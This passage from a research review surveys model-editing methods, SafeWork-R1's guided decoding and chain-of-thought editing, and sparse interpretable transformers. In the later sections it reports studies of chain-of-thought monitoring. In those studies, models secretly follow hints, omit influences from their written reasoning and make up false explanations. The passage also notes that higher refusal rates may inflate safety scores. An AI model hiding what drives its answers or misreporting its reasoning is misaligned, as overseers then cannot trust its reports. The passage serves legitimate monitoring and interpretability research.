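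*AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024) introduced null-space editing, which restricts the update to directions that a chosen set of protected keys doesn't use. Protecting (1, 0) in the example means the update can depend only on an input's second number. The edited matrix becomes [[1, 2], [0, 1]], which still sends (1, 1) to (3, 1) but now leaves (1, 0) unchanged. However, it sends (1, −1), which the ordinary edit left unchanged, to (−1, −1). Protecting that input as well would leave no free direction, making the edit impossible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so far more room, but the guarantee still covers only the protected keys.

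### What follows from an edited fact

Changing one fact should usually change others. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince as an example. If an editor gives Prince a new sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling should change, and so should the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. Prince's mother should stay the same.

*SUIT* (2025) reports a test of such implications on 100 single edits. After edits with AlphaEdit, the model correctly answered 48% of questions like the one about the sibling's profession and 21% of those whose answers follow by logic, such as whose sibling the new person is. With MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once, the figures were 26% and 19%. Both methods scored zero on questions like the one about Paisley Park, as did SUIT, the paper's new method.

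That last result is particularly poor because the answer is the name that the editor inserted. The edit probably never takes effect because "the founder of Paisley Park Records" produces a different key from "Prince". Scores on this benchmark may even overstate how well the methods work, since *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answer appeared word for word in the edit for 31.9% of the benchmark's questions about implications.

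Later work improves on these results partly by giving the editing method more information. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative gain over the best earlier method on questions that require two to four steps, but the researchers supplied the other facts that had to change along each chain. An operator correcting a real model would first need to identify those facts.

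Edited models also mishandle negation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) edited models to give Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French. The edited models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They gave the same answer even after an edit with the statement that her language was not English. All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets, which suggests that the edits linked a name to a word without storing a claim about the person.

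### Thousands of edits

Side effects add up when an operator keeps correcting the same model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's original results at 2,000 edits. Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases, although its score on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, the success rate was 49%, no better than choosing at random.

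The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, even though the edits concerned ordinary facts. Some success rates recovered between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, especially in GPT-J, but Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether the recovery was real. AlphaEdit did not work properly on Phi-3 or Gemma-2 even at 2,000 edits.

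Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that general ability collapsed after far fewer edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63% to 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, even though the edits still had a perfect success rate. Suresh and Hariharan had reported good results on a smaller Qwen model after 2,000 edits, but they did not test that model's general ability, so they could have missed a similar collapse.

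Anand also found damage that MMLU does not detect. When a model answers using retrieved documents, it has to choose between its memory and the documents. Anand gave each question a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy on unedited facts fell from 59% to 45% after 1,000 MEMIT edits, though the MMLU score barely changed. A gentle form of fine-tuning did not change the MMLU score at all but still reduced accuracy to 47%. Applying MEMIT's changes to any single layer barely affected how the model weighed evidence, so an operator checking layer by layer would have found no fault.

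Newer methods preserve a model's general abilities better, at least in the tests reported in their own papers. *HiEdit* (2026) reports general scores close to the original model's after up to 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. In *EngramEdit* (2026), the edited model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. This method changes entries in a separate memory indexed by short sequences of tokens, which limits how far a correction can spread. It works only on models that have such a memory, which offers some support for the roadmap's call for new architectures.

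### Editing in realistic use

Many published success rates for model editing come from unusually easy tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, then asked it the same questions again in the ordinary way. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, whereas earlier studies had typically reported about 96%. Two very weak methods pulled the average down, but even ROME reached only 58.5%.

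Earlier evaluators fed the model the correct words of the answer while it generated its output, and cut the output off at the correct length. In one comparison, letting the model stop by itself reduced the success rate of the editing method ROME on Llama-3-8B from 95% to 48%. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and kept repeating it. After 1,000 successive edits, the success rate averaged about 9% across methods and three models, and ROME's was 0.1%.

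For large numbers of factual updates, other methods may work better than editing. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared methods on 500,000 questions drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. It found that looking up current information, or continuing to train the model and merging the results, could outperform editing. Editing makes more sense when the operator needs only a few corrections and can test each one thoroughly.

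### From a steering vector to a weight edit

An operator who has found a useful steering vector may want to make its effect permanent. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert such vectors into small changes to individual attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) and neurons. Each change has the same column-times-row form as ROME's:

ΔW = λ v kᵀ

Here v is the steering direction, k picks out the inputs on which the component already affects that direction most, and λ sets the strength. The method sets λ to zero for components that have little to do with the behaviour, which leaves them unchanged. Ordinary steering shifts the whole activation, regardless of which components are responsible for the behaviour.

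The researchers tested refusal under jailbreak attacks, truthfulness, and reasoning length, using two models for each. They also measured how the edits affected performance on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics and programming. At equal performance on those tasks, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. The edits therefore offer a better trade-off than steering, though they may still reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length involved neurons across many layers.

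The edited model also runs on standard software, whereas steering requires access to the activations during every run. However, the operator can no longer adjust the strength in the middle of an answer. It makes sense to steer first, while mistakes are easy to undo, and to edit the weights only after steering has worked on new prompts. The edited model then needs its own tests, including tests of its safeguards, because anyone with the access needed to strengthen them can also weaken them.

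## Correcting a model's reasoning while it runs

An operator who wants to correct one faulty step in a model's reasoning may find it easier to change the words than the activations behind them. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab released a reasoning model for text and images with two ways of doing this. The lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an automatic method and one in which a person edits the chain of thought.

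### Choosing each continuation automatically

In the automatic method, SafeWork-R1 builds its answer in steps. At each step it proposes several continuations, and three value models score them for safety, values and knowledge. A separate module, the gate, reads the user's prompt and decides how much each score should count. If v(c) is the list of scores for a continuation c, and w is the list of weights from the gate, the model continues with

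c* = argmax w · v(c)

which is the candidate with the highest weighted total. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model can either decline or start explaining. The scores and weights here are invented:

| Candidate | Safety | Values | Knowledge | Total if w = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Total if w = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
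| Explain | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The model declines if the gate treats the prompt as a safety matter and explains if the gate treats it as a request for facts. A mistake by the gate could therefore deny someone useful safety advice.

The value models are trained to predict, from a partial answer, the reward that the finished answer would receive. This lets them reject an opening that is likely to lead to a harmful answer. But they can only choose among the continuations that SafeWork-R1 proposes, so if all of those are bad, they choose the least bad one.

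The lab tested the method with four candidates per step and a beam width of one, so the model kept only the best candidate each time. It used 1,000 prompts for safety, 2,200 for values and 4,700 for knowledge.

| Measure | Ordinary generation | With value models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 77.1 | 93.8 |
| Values score | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Knowledge score | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| Knowledge accuracy | 49.2% | 54.3% |

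The lab put together these test sets itself, and its own verifiers (models trained to grade answers) produced every figure except the last. If the value models learned from the same verifiers, which seems likely, the method was partly optimising for the scores used to evaluate it. When Shanghai AI Lab reviewed some of the dialogues from its jailbreak tests by hand, it also found answers with harmful content that the safety verifier had not scored as very harmful.

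The lab attributes the large gain in safety to the similarity of good responses to harmful requests. Most are refusals, which makes them an easy target for a value model. It also means the score could rise if the model simply refused more often, and the results don't report how many harmless requests it refused under guidance.

The comparison also gave the guided model more compute, because it considered four candidates at every step. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use extra compute, in which the model writes N complete answers and the best one is kept. The lab concedes that its method has no decisive advantage over best-of-N on knowledge questions when both use the same compute. It reports no best-of-N figures for safety, so the 16.7-point gain there may be partly due to the extra candidates.

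### Editing the chain of thought by hand

The manual method gives the user an interface like the "track changes" mode of a word processor. The user corrects faulty reasoning, and software identifies the changed words. In early experiments, direct editing had "limited effectiveness". When the edited text was put back into the conversation, the model could stop addressing the question or fail to use the corrections.

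The lab therefore has a small language model condense the edited reasoning into a hint. SafeWork-R1 then starts again with the original question and the hint as a new prompt. This corrects only the new run, so it falls short of the roadmap's goal of real-time control.

The system finds a good hint by repeatedly shortening the text, keeping each shorter version only if SafeWork-R1 still reaches a reference answer, and stopping after four failures in a row. This method requires a reference answer, which exam questions come with but an operator supervising new work will seldom have.

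The main test used 10,830 exam questions that the model had first answered wrongly. The table gives the share it then got right.

| Correction | Within one round | Within four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue | 65.18% | 80.35% |
| Edited thought hint | 74.89% | 86.69% |
| Thought hint and calculation hint | 80.57% | 92.41% |

Hints also used less compute than dialogue over several rounds, with about 12,900 tokens by the fourth compared with 35,600. When the same questions came up again, accuracy was over 90% if the prompt contained the final corrected reasoning and about 60% if it contained the whole dialogue. The model's weights don't change, so the correction lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying it.

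It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the editing itself. A calculation hint may reveal part of the solution, perhaps more than a person would reveal in an ordinary reply. The lab also doesn't report how many questions the model would have got right just by trying again, which matters because its answers vary from run to run.

### Whether the text drives the answer

Both methods depend on the written reasoning actually influencing the answer. They do not involve the model's activations, which the lab's toolkit DeepSight can read.

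*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting sentences into the reasoning of three open models. Each of the 50 requests had one highly predictable item in its answer, such as Einstein in a list of the century's five greatest scientists. The inserted sentence was an instruction to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a superficially reasonable one. Across 45,000 answers, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time without the insertion and 7–44% of the time with it.

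The models were much less reliable when asked why they had left the item out. They acknowledged the absurd reason in only 1–18% of cases, depending on the model, and the reasonable one in 14–71%. Otherwise they usually made up another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Asking the model is therefore not a reliable way to check whether an edit worked.

Models are harder to divert when they can check what someone has inserted. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models on problems they could solve, interfering with each model's reasoning at five points. The seven interventions included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after writing something like "Wait". Recovery could take a lot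 of extra computation, since irrelevant text made the reasoning more than three times as long on average.

Most of these interventions insert something useless or false into sound reasoning, whereas an operator would want to correct faulty reasoning. Even so, a model that re-examines everything in its reasoning might also reject a correction, which could be one reason direct editing worked poorly for the lab.

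Editing a model's reasoning could make its answer worse even if the edit doesn't change the meaning. Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention. Von Recum and colleagues think this happened because the paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt, which fell from about 15% of sentences to under 8%, and the models then continued in the same confident style.

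### What the reasoning leaves out

Even if a model's written reasoning influences its answer, something else may influence it too. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models questions with hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they used. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

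These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why harder tasks should require a model to write down some of its reasoning. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The model may still leave other relevant reasoning out of the text.

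METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts and gave them clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from simple statements to puzzles that a model could solve only by working through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with the harder clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them more open about using them.

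METR then had another model judge, from the question, reasoning and answer alone, whether a clue had been used. The judge caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These results are impressive, but the method might still be impractical for detecting rare misconduct. If 100 of every 100,000 runs were dishonest, a monitor with these error rates would catch about 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 3,800 honest runs.

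The pattern holds for newer models. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. All of them secretly followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, with the excess ranging from 3 percentage points to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the largest excess was 5 points. But models differ in which calculations they need to write out. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without written reasoning, while most of the others could not.

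The most serious counterexample comes from medicine. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had a small Qwen model diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. To measure the influence of one item in the record, they sampled the model's reasoning 1,000 times with the item and 1,000 times without it, then calculated

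R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the item and p₀ the share without it. If the model were right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, the item would have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry about the thyroid hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. When the researchers added the item only after the reasoning had settled on an answer, it had just 7% of its full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence had come through the reasoning.

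This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's harder clues took several written steps to decipher, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable once an influence needs enough consecutive steps of its own. They tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters and studied only harmless influences.

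Hand editing SafeWork-R1's reasoning should therefore work best on the kind of error the lab tested, such as a wrong step in an exam solution, which an operator can cross out. It may not work on a biased diagnosis, because there may be no particular sentence in the reasoning that contains the bias.

### Models built to be understood

The roadmap's call for new architectures suggests another approach, training models whose internal calculations people can follow directly. SafeWork-R1 is a standard Qwen model with further training, so it does not use this approach. Barez and colleagues list several families of methods for it, including some that limit how many features or attention links a model uses. The clearest demonstration so far comes from limiting how many weights a model uses.

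In an ordinary, "dense" model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

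They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model did depend on it.

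One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose sign indicates which kind it is. Later, an attention head finds the mark and copies its kind to the point where the text ends.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. With invented numbers, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. The same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is the sort of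 prediction the roadmap calls for, because it came from understanding the mechanism and held for inputs outside the original task.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the model easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and considers the method infeasible for frontier models. Even these small circuits each took about a day of a researcher's time.

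Much of a sparse model also remains obscure. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up reliably for about 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Even these rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

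Gao and colleagues see more promise in using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, to avoid having to explain a whole frontier model.
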